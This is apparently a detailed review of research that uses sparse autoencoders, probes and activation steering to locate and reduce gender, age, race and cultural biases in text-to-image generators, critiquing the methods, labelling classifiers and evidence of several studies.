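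It isn't obvious which of these features are stereotypes. An invented person has no gender identity, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, so "male" can only mean that the person looks male to a viewer or a classifier. A moustache is part of looking male, so it comes close to being the attribute itself. Short hair is a visual correlate. It is more common among men, but many women have it too, so a generator that gave it only to men would be exaggerating a real difference.

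Side pose is the best candidate for a stereotype, because nothing about being male makes a person turn away from the camera. But the generator could also have picked up a photographic convention, if photographers happened to shoot the older men in the training pictures from the side. To decide between these explanations, an auditor would need to know how often men and women of each age appear in profile in the training pictures, and whether the generator exaggerates the difference.

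The researchers also report that they could change gender separately from side pose, short hair and smiling. In their examples, they make a face more masculine or feminine without turning it, and vice versa. This suggests that the generator represents pose and gender separately and that the two merely tend to occur together.

Researchers who name features by hand from edited pictures can see that strengthening a feature shortens a person's hair, but not whether the feature is active whenever hair is short. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the generator normally relies on the feature, a problem that affects all steering experiments.

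### Why race changed least

On Stable Diffusion, FD for race fell from 64% to 46% of its highest possible value, while FD for gender and age both ended below 7%. Shi and colleagues also scaled the race features less evenly than those for gender and age. They multiplied the features for "Black" by 5 and those for "Asian" and "Indian" by 1.5, and left those for "white" unchanged. They suggest that imbalanced data made the results for race unstable, and say that some racial features still need to be identified precisely.

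Strengthening the "Black" features often gave the people in the pictures short hair, which was one of the features that made a face look male in the gender experiments. An edit meant to change only race may therefore also change perceived gender.

Race may also be spread over too many features for this kind of search to find. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a similar problem with a language model that made credit decisions. Steering the model's activations showed that information about race affected its decisions, but a search of the sparse dictionary found no race-related features. The paper suggests that the information was distributed across many features, or that a dictionary of about 16,000 features was too small to isolate it. Stable Diffusion's dictionary was about a third of that size. If the same thing happens in image generators, failing to find a feature for race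 does not show that the generator ignores race.

### A gender direction in the text encoder

SAE Debias doesn't use any pictures to find its features. It relies on the gender directions that Wu and colleagues computed from short biographies, here written Δ(P) for profession P: the men's average feature scores minus the women's. When someone asks for a picture of a person in that profession, the method shifts the vector z for the profession's name before passing it to the denoiser:

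z ← z + γ · DΔ(P)

D is the dictionary's decoder, and γ is a small negative number. If the profession isn't one of the 28 in the biographies, the method blends the stored directions, giving more weight to those most similar to the new profession.

The direction describes the text encoder, not the denoiser. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the same text encoder, so the gender direction for "nurse" would be the same in both even if one generated far more male nurses than the other. The denoiser might make no use of a large difference in the text vectors, or amplify a very small one. To test whether the text encoder's association affects the images, an auditor can shift the vector and count the men and women in the resulting pictures.

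It isn't clear that the direction captures a stereotype, even within the text. Wu and colleagues kept the names and pronouns in the biographies, so one average comes from texts full of "he" and the other from texts full of "she". Much of the difference could be the encoder's representation of those words. It would be a stereotype if the word "nurse" alone resembled the women's texts.

In this formula, Δ(P) points from the women's texts to the men's, so a negative γ moves every profession towards the women's texts. That should reduce a male skew among plumbers, but it would worsen a female skew among nurses unless the researchers reversed γ's sign for such professions.

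In the main test, Wu and colleagues generated ten pictures for each of 83 professions and measured the average share of the more common gender. The method reduced this share from 85.2% to 83.5% in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a difference of 14 pictures out of 830. A generator that picked either gender with equal probability would score about 62%, because ten pictures would rarely split five and five, so the method closed roughly 7% of the gap between the original score and an unbiased one. In SDXL, the skew fell by more than 6%, but a standard score for image quality and variety also fell, from 13.8 to 10.3.

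The reduction in skew is weak evidence that the method found gender, because in one of the paper's own comparisons, subtracting an average profession reduced the skew about as much as subtracting a gender difference. The researchers replaced the difference between the men's and women's scores with their average, which contains no contrast between the genders. The skew was 81.5% with the average and 81.9% with the original method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 82.8% and 82.5% on 2.1. With the average, the generators also drew the wrong gender more often when the prompt specified one.

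### Where the labels come from

Both methods need someone to label gender, age or race before the search begins. Labels are often needed even when the dictionary is trained without them. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026), for example, researchers trained dictionaries without labels but needed labelled data to choose which features to change. The selection method also affects the result. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues compared three ways of selecting gender features from a dictionary of CLIP's image vectors. Selecting by CLIP's own text scores failed to find relevant features. Selecting the features whose activity differed most between pictures of men and women removed more gender skew from image searches than selecting with a linear probe did.

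For the face model, Shi and colleagues got their labels from FairFace, a classifier that estimates gender, age and race from a photograph of a face. They used these labels to train the small classifier, whose weights determined which features scored highly. They also used FairFace to check whether the correction had worked. If FairFace misclassifies short-haired women as men, the feature for short hair will get a high "male" score, and giving more women short hair will appear to improve the balance.

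There is some evidence that FairFace relies on such cues. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021), Kirchler, Graf and colleagues gradually edited faces and tracked FairFace's gender prediction. Short hair moved the prediction to "male" even when they added make-up, and removing most of a man's facial hair moved it to "female". They tried this on only two faces, but *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) describes a separate experiment in which Balakrishnan and colleagues also found that hair length and facial hair biased gender classifiers. DiffLens found the same cues, so its features may partly reflect how FairFace recognises gender rather than how the generator represents it.

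For Stable Diffusion, the researchers trained a small classifier on pictures generated from prompts such as "a male old Indian person" and used the words in each prompt as the labels. This avoids FairFace's mistakes when choosing features, but it brings in the generator's own stereotypes. If Stable Diffusion gives everyone it draws as "Indian" similar clothes, a feature for those clothes could score as a feature for race.

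How much do labelling errors distort the measured skew? Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, had people label 6,000 generated pictures and compared the results with seven automatic tools. FairFace correctly identified 98.7% of the men but only 88.3% of the women. BLIP-2, the model that Wu and colleagues used as their judge, had almost identical figures. If a is the accuracy for men and b the accuracy for women, the true share of men p follows from the measured share p̂:

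p = (p̂ − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

With FairFace's figures, a measured share of 50% men corresponds to a true share of 44%, so a generator that appears balanced would be drawing 56% women. Its FD would be about 0.08 instead of zero. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* reports that even a classifier with about 97% accuracy misjudged a gender share by 5% of its value. That error is larger than some of the improvements earlier debiasing papers claimed.

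These corrections may be too large for DiffLens. Lyu and colleagues tested whole scenes, some with several people or no visible face, whereas the DiffLens pictures were close-ups. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that FairFace's gender labels matched the prompt for 99.2% of 40,000 generated pictures. Labelling errors of a few percent could easily account for the last few hundredths of an FD score, but they couldn't produce a large skew. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), for example, a different classifier labelled 76.4% of 8,100 pictures as male, and one of the researchers agreed with its labels for 48 of 50 pictures checked by hand.

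Race and age labels are less certain. In the same test of 40,000 pictures, FairFace matched the prompt 79% of the time for race and 71% for age, with five categories each. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 96% for race, on 1,832 faces from pictures of several people who were all supposed to belong to the same demographic group. Both tests assume that each picture matches its prompt, so they count an accurate FairFace label as an error when the generator has drawn someone who doesn't match.

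Human judges also disagree about the race of people in generated images. For *EquiSteer* (2026), two people labelled the race of people in generated portraits and disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the best classifier. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) found that two human labellers disagreed considerably over who looked Hispanic, and that the AI model they were checking tended to use that label for people they saw as white. A feature that scores highly for a racial category may therefore represent appearances that viewers would categorize differently.

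Shi and colleagues used two genders and four races (white, Black, Asian and Indian), so their classifier had to put a Latino face into one of the four. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) started from the seven races that FairFace can distinguish and used five, including Latino. An even split requires 25% Black faces under the first scheme and 20% under the second, so a set of pictures that is balanced under one scheme can be skewed under the other.

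Shi and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both acknowledge that their methods leave out people who are neither male nor female, and Shi and colleagues also mention people of mixed race. Adding another option to the classifier may not fix this. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used an automatic labeller with a "nonbinary" option, and the labeller assigned that label to 332 of about 5.7 million people in generated pictures. A dictionary might well contain a feature for androgynous faces, but with labels like these DiffLens could only rank it as evidence for "male" or "female", or leave it out.

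## Where is a choice made when the prompt leaves it open?

Shi and colleagues trained their Stable Diffusion dictionary using pictures whose prompts named a gender, age or race. Zaleska and colleagues suspected that a generator handles a requested attribute differently from one the prompt leaves open, so they designed probes that work without naming the attribute. They wanted to find the layers that determine, for example, whether "a photo of a person" shows a man or a woman.

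Researchers usually look for such layers by injecting a second prompt. They generate a picture from a neutral prompt such as "portrait of a doctor" but feed "image of a woman" to a single cross-attention layer. If the doctor becomes a woman, that layer can influence gender. This method only works on layers that take the prompt as input, so it can't test self-attention layers. The injected prompt also specifies a gender, whereas the researchers want to study what happens when the prompt doesn't.

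Zaleska and colleagues instead fitted probes at every layer and step of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used activations from about 3,000 pictures, nearly all generated from neutral prompts such as "a headshot of a person", and took the labels from an outside classifier.

### Self-attention and cross-attention

Probes predicted gender more accurately from activations taken right after self-attention than from those right after cross-attention. Accuracy peaked near the middle block, the U-Net's bottleneck. In the first steps of a run, the probes did little better than guessing.

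To steer with a probe, the researchers treat its weights w as a direction and add that direction to the activation H:

H′ = H + α · w/‖w‖

The size of α sets the strength of the steering, and its sign determines whether the picture moves towards "man" or "woman". They choose one of the two at random for each batch of pictures. They steer two to four layers, starting after step 15, when the probes are more reliable.

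They compared steering after self-attention with steering after cross-attention in the same blocks. They also fine-tuned each kind of layer on pictures from specific prompts ("a face of a young doctor") relabelled with the general prompt ("a face of a doctor"). The table gives the fairness discrepancy, where a lower value means closer to an even split.

| Attribute (classes) | Unchanged model | Steering, cross-attention | Steering, self-attention | Fine-tuning, cross-attention | Fine-tuning, self-attention |
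|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 | 0.535 | 0.463 |
| Age (3) | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.681 | 0.770 |
| Race (4) | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 | 0.449 | 0.524 |

If every prompt were equally skewed, steering would take gender from a 90/10 split to 76/24 when applied after cross-attention and to 56/44 when applied after self-attention. Stronger steering doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the pictures stayed about equally similar to the originals (0.86 on CLIP's similarity score). With fine-tuning, self-attention did better than cross-attention for gender but worse for age and race, and age ended up slightly more skewed than in the unchanged model.

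Zaleska and colleagues explain the steering result by arguing that the choice of gender must come from the initial noise, because "A photo of a person" contains no word for gender and so gives cross-attention no information about it. They suggest that the noise contains scattered cues, perhaps favouring a certain hairstyle in one part of the picture and lipstick in another. Self-attention lets different parts of the picture exchange information, so it could combine these cues into one consistent person.

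This hypothesis is reasonable, and one of their side experiments is consistent with it. They usually averaged each activation over the whole image before fitting a probe, but probes fitted to ten randomly chosen positions steered almost as well (an FD of 0.136, compared with 0.094). Information about gender therefore seems to be present in many parts of the image. But they didn't test the central claim that self-attention puts it there by combining cues. They could have changed the noise in one region to see whether the rest of the person changed too, or prevented regions from exchanging information to see whether the faces became inconsistent.

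The comparison between the two kinds of attention is also biased toward self-attention. For a fixed prompt, cross-attention uses the same few vectors in every run, so its output can differ between a picture of a man and one of a woman only in how much weight each vector gets. Self-attention takes its values from the picture, which is different in every run. We should therefore expect gender to be easier to read after self-attention, whether or not self-attention determines it.

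The steering comparison is open to a similar doubt. In Stable Diffusion's blocks, self-attention and cross-attention add their outputs to the same running total, one right after the other, so a vector added after either one reaches nearly all the same later computations. The large difference in FD mostly shows that the self-attention probes found a better direction for gender, and is much weaker evidence that the choice is made in self-attention.

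Cross-attention also affects defaults more than the explanation suggests. "CEO" doesn't name a gender either, yet nearly all the CEOs Stable Diffusion generated were men, and Orgad and her co-authors changed defaults by editing only cross-attention. A more careful hypothesis would be that the prompt and sampler settings together set the odds, while the noise determines each run's outcome.

### What the noise already settles

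Some samplers are deterministic, meaning that they add no further randomness after the initial noise. With such a sampler, the model, prompt and noise together fix the whole picture, including the person's gender. In Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, this appears as a short proof. If Xₜ is the partly denoised picture at any step and Y is an attribute of the finished one, then:

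H(Y | Xₜ) = 0 and I(Xₜ; Y) = H(Y)

H measures uncertainty and I measures shared information. The first equation means that Xₜ leaves no uncertainty about the attribute, and the second that Xₜ contains all the information there is about it. Both hold at every step, including the first, when Xₜ is pure noise. So the information about gender is present from the start and only becomes easier to extract.

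To measure how easily a face's attributes can be predicted from the noise, Chen and colleagues trained image classifiers on the noise and on later stages from a generator that draws faces without a prompt. The classifiers predicted whether the finished face would look male with 58.9% accuracy from the noise and 96.2% from the finished picture, where guessing would give 50%. Across seven attributes, accuracy from noise alone was between 74% and 89% for the fifth of faces where the attribute was clearest, but close to chance for the least clear fifth. These results support the idea that the noise contains usable cues, though they don't show which layers combine those cues.

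Gender may also become hard to reverse well before the picture is finished. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used a prompt for a man in the early steps, then switched to the same prompt for a woman. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, a woman appeared in only 50% to 81% of the finished pictures. Gender formed later in a fourth generator, PixArt-Σ. These prompts named the gender, so the timing could differ when the prompt leaves it open.

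Zaleska and colleagues used steering to change the depicted person's gender after step 15, when their probes could already predict it. Steering can evidently change an outcome that is already predictable, so its success at a given layer and step doesn't show that the generator determines the outcome there without steering.

### Default choices and prompted ones

Zaleska and colleagues also tested whether activations differ when an attribute appears by default and when the prompt asks for it. For instance, they compared activations from pictures of men generated with the prompt "a photo of a person" with those from pictures generated with "a photo of a man". They then trained a probe to identify which prompt each activation came from.

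| Prompt compared with the default pictures | Test accuracy (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|
| "a photo of a man" | 62% |
| "a photo of a woman" | 71% |
| "a photo of an older person" | 69% |
| "a photo of a younger person" | 89% |
| "a photo of a dark hair person" | 89% |
| "a photo of a light hair person" | 80% |
| "a photo of a happy person" | 79% |
| "a photo of a sad person" | 57% |

They conclude that the generator uses different internal mechanisms in the two cases. The results show only that the activations differ, and for men the two sets overlap heavily, since the probe was wrong nearly four times in ten. Different words give cross-attention different vectors, which could change the activations even if the rest of the process were the same. The pictures may differ too, since people drawn in response to "younger" could be much younger than those who came out young without that prompt. A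 useful baseline would compare two neutral wordings, such as "a photo of a person" and "a headshot of a person". If a probe could separate those with 62% accuracy, the result for men would be very little evidence of different mechanisms.

The paper's steering test suggests that default and prompted gender have a lot in common. Probes trained on neutral prompts reduced gender FD to 0.089, and probes trained on prompts that named a gender reduced it to 0.087. The neutral probes changed the pictures a little less (a similarity of 0.883 to the originals, compared with 0.850). All four published scores for the probes trained on gendered prompts are identical to those in the paper's main gender result, so that result appears to come from the kind of prompt the method was meant to avoid.

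Separate evidence suggests that requested and unstated details develop differently over a run. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its accuracy on details from the prompt stayed roughly constant from the early steps to the late ones, while its accuracy on details the prompt left open tended to rise. An auditor who studied only requested attributes could therefore expect unstated ones to be readable much earlier than they are.

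Naming an attribute can also change other things in the picture. Chakraborty and colleagues used four generators to make pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts for a man and a woman in the same job. In all four, the women were more often posing or idle and the men more often working. The women also looked younger in 79 of 80 combinations of occupation and generator, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the generator. A "gender" direction learned from these pairs would partly capture age and posture.

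The extra differences also depend on the rest of the prompt. When the prompt named no occupation, the gap in activity disappeared, but bare shoulders became much more common in the pictures of women. Two auditors who named gender in different prompts could therefore get noticeably different directions. Men and women may differ in some of the same ways when the prompt doesn't specify gender, but an auditor has to check this on pictures from such prompts.

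The same problem affects claims about which parts of a generator are responsible for an attribute. Yamamoto and colleagues scored 1,375 components of Stable Diffusion 3.5 using pairs of prompts such as "red door" and "blue door", and replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring components in one run with those from the other. Across five attributes, replacing four components changed the attribute in 56% of pictures and replacing 32 changed it in 86%, compared with 8% and 13% for components picked at random. This is good evidence about how the generator produces a requested colour, but the experiments don't test whether the same components determine the colour when the prompt is just "a door".

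So prompts that name an attribute are a practical way to find a direction that changes it, especially when the generator's default is so strong that few images depart from it. But these prompts are poor evidence of when, where or how often the generator adds the attribute unprompted.

### The president of the USA

Zaleska and colleagues also tried their method on a default involving specific people. Given the prompt "a photo of the USA president", the larger model SDXL usually draws Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. The researchers trained probes to separate pictures of Obama from the rest, selected the 20 best of 70 self-attention layers, and steered 100 pictures towards Obama.

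| Layers steered | Success rate | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the most accurate probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 chosen at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All | 91% | 0.779 |

Probe accuracy was clearly useful for choosing layers. Steering all layers gained another eight percentage points but damaged the pictures, sometimes severely at higher strengths. The comparison with random layers is harder to interpret because there is no figure for the unsteered pictures, and some of the 51% would presumably have shown Obama anyway. The random layers' high similarity score also partly reflects failed steering, since a picture that still shows Trump will closely resemble the original.

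Because the researchers selected self-attention layers here, the experiment doesn't help to decide whether the choice is made in self-attention or cross-attention. Their test on FLUX.1 doesn't help either, because the model's joint attention blurs that distinction. Steering ten of its layers toward women raised their share from 61% to 98%, and steering toward men raised theirs from 39% to 95%, so the method at least works on such models.

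### Information that the generator may not use

An accurate probe may have learned to do the task largely by itself, without the activations representing the attribute in an organised way. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which studied how a language model represents parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

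A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy revealed much less about the language model. Which layer looked best also depended on the measure. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 versus 26.0).

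Zaleska and colleagues used linear probes, which are the safer choice, but they also ranked layers by accuracy. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, activations near the middle contain 1,280 numbers, while those in the outer blocks contain 320 or 640. The layers they chose for steering are all among the widest. With about 3,000 pictures, a linear probe on 1,280 numbers can closely fit even random labels on its training pictures. The paper's method section defines a layer's score as accuracy on a training set, although its plots show accuracy on test pictures, which this kind of overfitting doesn't improve. Part of the peak near the middle block could therefore reflect width. Width can't explain the advantage of self-attention, because both kinds of attention have the same width within a block.

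A control task doesn't show whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer. Probes still recovered tense from the models' representations of other sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, within about two percentage points of the accuracy for models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the models' pre-trained word vectors. Similarly, a layer in an image generator could contain readable information about gender that later layers don't use.

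*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between the layers where information about stereotypes is most readable and those where it has the most influence. The researchers gave three language models questions with either the correct answer or a stereotyped one attached, and trained probes to tell the two apart. They also estimated how much each layer's activations affected the models' preference between answers, a measure called attribution. Probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers and attribution at the final layer, a gap of 53% of the network's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

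These figures somewhat exaggerate the separation. The final layer feeds the output directly, so a peak in attribution there is unsurprising. Attribution also became detectable much earlier, at layer 11 in Llama, before the probe's peak at layer 15. The study compared only the peaks, so it doesn't show that the middle layers had no influence. But it does show that an auditor shouldn't assume the layer with the most accurate probe is also the most influential. The comparison is more complicated in an image generator, because it runs through all its layers again at every step.

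Zaleska and colleagues' steering tests answer part of the objection. If later layers ignored the directions that the probes found, adding those directions would not have changed gender so reliably, and layers with accurate probes would not have done better than random layers at producing Obama. The generator can evidently respond to this information, but the tests don't show that it relies on the same information in an ordinary run. Researchers could test this by taking two runs of "a photo of a person", one that produced a man and one that produced a woman, and swapping only their self-attention outputs. If the man became a woman, that would be much stronger evidence that self-attention carries the choice.

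## What has been found about places and cultures?

Prompts that name no country tend to give American-looking pictures. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) measured this in five open models, using 36 subjects such as houses, chefs and farmers. The researchers grouped the pictures by visual similarity and compared how each country's pictures were spread across the groups. The closest match was between pictures from prompts that named no country and those for the United States, with a similarity of 0.892 (95% confidence interval 0.844 to 0.931). The other countries were China, India, Kenya, Korea and Nigeria, so the default could be generally Western rather than specifically American.

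Cultural bias can enter before the generator starts work, because in many commercial systems a language model first rewrites the prompt. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, gave three such systems 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", with and without a country. Adding the United States changed the rewritten prompt least, followed by the United Kingdom. This comparison favours both countries, because the prompts without a country were in English and most of the others were not. But the rewriting also put snow, chalets or the Alps into nearly every Swiss prompt, whatever its topic. When the researchers gave both the original and rewritten prompts to two generators that don't rewrite, kangaroos became typical of the Australian pictures only with the rewritten prompts. An auditor who finds an active kangaroo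 feature should therefore check the rewritten prompt before attributing the kangaroo to the generator.

Naming a country in the prompt introduces further defaults. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covers 160,000 generated pictures of ten everyday things in 16 countries. The road was dirt or gravel in 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria and paved in 85% of those for the United States. In the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone. Roads and houses do differ between countries, and these figures don't show how much the generators exaggerate the differences. An explanation based on the model's internal features has to cover both why a street looks Western when the prompt names no country and why the word "Nigeria" changes the road surface.

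### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

The most detailed internal study is *Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), from a different team than DiffLens. The researchers collected 7,932 photographs from 15 language regions and gave each two captions, one naming a cultural style, as in "an Italian architecture", and one naming only the object. They translated the captions into the local language and used them as prompts for two multilingual generators, PEA-Diffusion and AltDiffusion. Vision-language models then assigned each generated image to one of the 15 regions or labelled it unrecognisable. Random guessing among these 16 options would be right about 6% of the time.

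To find what they call culture-sensitive neurons, which are features of a sparse dictionary, the researchers took four steps:

1. For every layer of the text encoder, they measured the attention between the word naming the culture and the noun. It peaked at layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 in AltDiffusion.
2. They trained a TopK dictionary of 4,096 features on the attention values in that layer.
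3. They scored each feature by how often it was active for a culture, multiplied by its average strength when active. This comes to the same thing as its average activity over all samples.
4. They kept the few highest-scoring features for each culture and dropped any that were also strong for plain nouns.

They then set these features to zero (masking) or multiplied their activity by about seven (amplifying). The table shows how often the judges picked the right region.

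| Prompt | Change to the features | PEA-Diffusion | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | None | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| Object only | Culture features amplified | 33.9% | 30.1% |
| Object only | Random features amplified | 21.0% | 20.4% |
| Culture named | None | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Culture named | Culture features masked | 7.7% | 12.0% |
| Culture named | Random features masked | 33.0% | 42.5% |

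The researchers conclude that the generators have the cultural knowledge but don't activate it enough, which they describe as a hypothesis with converging support, not a proven result. The table supports it for part of the shortfall. Both generators did better when the prompt named the culture, so they can draw more cultural content than they do from plain prompts. Amplifying the culture features also helped, closing 88% of the gap between plain and explicit prompts in PEA-Diffusion but only a third of it in AltDiffusion. Multiplying a feature that is at zero leaves it at zero, so these features must already have been slightly active for the plain prompts.

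Even with the culture named, the judges failed to identify the region in more than half of the pictures. Some of these failures could come from missing knowledge in the models, and others from objects that look much the same everywhere, such as a metal box, or from the judges' mistakes. On 100 captions from outside the benchmark, amplification raised the score from 15% to 22% in PEA-Diffusion and from 15% to 20% in AltDiffusion. These gains of seven and five pictures could easily be due to chance. Training a small added module at the chosen layer worked better, reaching 35% and 32%, but that module learned from the benchmark's photographs, so its success doesn't show that the knowledge was already in the models.

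It is also unclear how specific the layer and the features are to culture. A plain prompt contains no word for a culture, so the first step mainly finds the layer where an adjective and its noun interact most. The prompt "a wooden box" might produce a peak at the same layer, but the researchers report no test with ordinary adjectives.

Masking lowered the score too much to have removed only the effect of the culture word. With the culture named and its features masked, PEA-Diffusion scored 7.7%, compared with 21.7% when the prompt never mentioned a culture. Masking may also have removed cultural cues that came from the language of the prompt, or it may have damaged the pictures. The paper gives no quality scores for the masked pictures that would settle this. Random masking is also a weak control, since most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive at any moment and masking an inactive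 feature does nothing.

A better control is to mask one culture's features and test the model on other cultures. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, did this for models that answer questions about pictures. In Qwen2.5-VL, masking the neurons selected for a culture lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on questions about that culture and by 0.6 points on questions about others. In LLaVA, masking the neurons chosen by one selection method lowered accuracy by 4.4 points both on the culture they were selected for and on the others, so those neurons weren't specific to any culture. Comparing them only with random neurons, which lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, would not have shown this.

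*Where Culture Fades* has no such test, so some of its features could represent something as general as "traditional style". Its evidence that the features are specific to particular cultures consists of examples rather than measurements. The strongest features differed between the six cultures whose scores the paper plots for PEA-Diffusion, and activating the Chinese, Japanese, Italian, German or Ukrainian features with the same English prompt gave visibly different pictures.

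### Does the language of the prompt matter?

*Where Culture Fades* describes pictures losing local character when people write prompts in their own language. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, found nearly the opposite problem. They named 171 cultural identities in prompts such as "a photo of a German person", translated the prompts into 13 languages, and ran them through seven generators. In six of the seven, pictures from prompts in the same language resembled each other more, on average, than pictures for the same identity did. Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, whichever identity they named.

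AltDiffusion, one of the two generators in *Where Culture Fades*, was the exception, but it too followed the language more than the meaning for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers hadn't explicitly trained it on. So a generator may treat a translated prompt much like the English original if it handles the language well, but may otherwise respond to the look of the language and produce stock images of the place. If so, the fading effect may not carry over to generators trained mainly on English.

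The answer also depends on what researchers measure. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined social relations, such as whether a teacher lectures the class or leans in to listen to a pupil. All six systems they tested favoured equality over hierarchy, and switching from English to Chinese didn't reverse this or any of the other five preferences they measured. Naming China had more effect, but it mostly changed how strong a preference was.

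Holtermann and her co-authors also examined two text encoders by passing the output of successive layers to the denoiser. The influence of the prompt's language generally grew in the later layers, although for European languages in one of the models it faded again. This evidence, which does not rely on adding an adjective to the prompt, supports the idea that the text encoder contributes to the cultural look of a picture.

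### Brazil in CLIP and DINOv2

An auditor can also train a dictionary on a separate vision model and use it to describe finished pictures, as Bohacek and colleagues did with DINOv2. Whether an auditor can learn anything about countries this way depends on the vision model. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) compared DINOv2, which learned from images alone, with CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features for CLIP and a similar one for DINOv2, using the same 1.2 million photographs.

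One CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responded to the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols but not to the Belgian flag, and a third responded to American symbols, including a portrait of George Washington. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports features for Ireland and Germany, so country features have been found in CLIP with more than one dictionary.

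The researchers found nothing comparable in DINOv2. The closest match to the Brazil feature was active on the Brazilian pictures, but photographs of lamps activated it most strongly. The researchers judged this by eye from a few pictures, and they don't report how many countries they searched for.

DINOv2 contains information about countries, even if no single feature stands for one. In *LLMGeo* (2024), researchers guessed a photograph's location from the most similar photographs with known locations. They got the country right 28% of the time with DINOv2's vectors and 31% with CLIP's. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap after further training on pictures of landmarks: two sizes of DINOv2 scored 29% to 32%, and CLIP scored 36%.

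The vision model determines whether a geographic assumption can appear in the audit under a country's name. If a generator puts dirt roads in its pictures of Nigeria, a CLIP dictionary might show an active "Nigeria" feature, while a DINOv2 dictionary could at best show features for dirt and gravel. An auditor who expects country names will miss the assumption in the DINOv2 results. For some purposes, however, the dirt and gravel features are more useful because they describe what the generator added.

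### What a country feature might represent

Stevens and colleagues illustrate their Brazil feature with typical postcard subjects. The feature could represent national symbols, famous places, the way tourists photograph the country, or ordinary life there. Testing it on other pictures could distinguish these possibilities, but nobody has yet reported doing so.

| What the feature may represent | Result to expect |
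|---|---|
| Flags and other symbols | It switches off when someone paints out the symbols |
| Landmarks | It stays off for unremarkable streets in the same city |
| Tourist photography | It responds more to visitors' pictures of a place than to residents' |
| Ordinary life | It responds to everyday kitchens and bus stops, and less to those of neighbouring countries |

A photograph of Rossio square in Lisbon, which has a wave-patterned pavement much like Copacabana's, would help show whether the feature responds to the pattern or to Brazil. To test for everyday life, an auditor could run a CLIP dictionary on GeoDE and DollarStreet, two collections of everyday objects photographed around the world, which *DIG In* (2023) uses to evaluate generators. There is some reason to expect more than landmarks, because in *G^3* (2022) a linear probe on CLIP predicted the country of street-level photographs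 correctly 61% of the time. But a probe can use everything in CLIP's vector, and the Brazil feature may contain only a small part of that.

If a country feature mainly represents symbols, it will mislead an audit. *Culture in Action* (2025) lists what generators exaggerate in pictures of Brazilian celebrations, and the top three are swimwear, Brazilian flags and favelas. With a feature for symbols, the picture with the most flags would score as the most Brazilian, and an ordinary office in São Paulo might not register. The scores in *Where Culture Fades* have a related weakness. Experts removed stereotyped photographs from the benchmark, but a judge only has to name the region, which is easier when a generated picture is full of clichés. Amplification could therefore raise the score by adding clichés.

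The American default is especially hard to find this way. The "United States" feature may stay off for a suburban kitchen that any viewer would call American, because the kitchen contains no national symbol such as a portrait of George Washington. The default would show up in features for large fridges, wide paved roads and detached houses. To recognise it, an auditor would have to compare the features for "a kitchen" with those for kitchens in many named countries and find the closest match.

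There is much less evidence on places than on gender. For gender, researchers have found features and fitted probes in the denoisers of several generators, and have tested them on thousands of pictures from prompts that left gender open. For places, they have looked inside only a few text encoders, and *Where Culture Fades* found its features with prompts that named the culture. As with gender, studying the text encoder can't explain why the prompt "a street" produces an American-looking street on one run and a French-looking one on the next.

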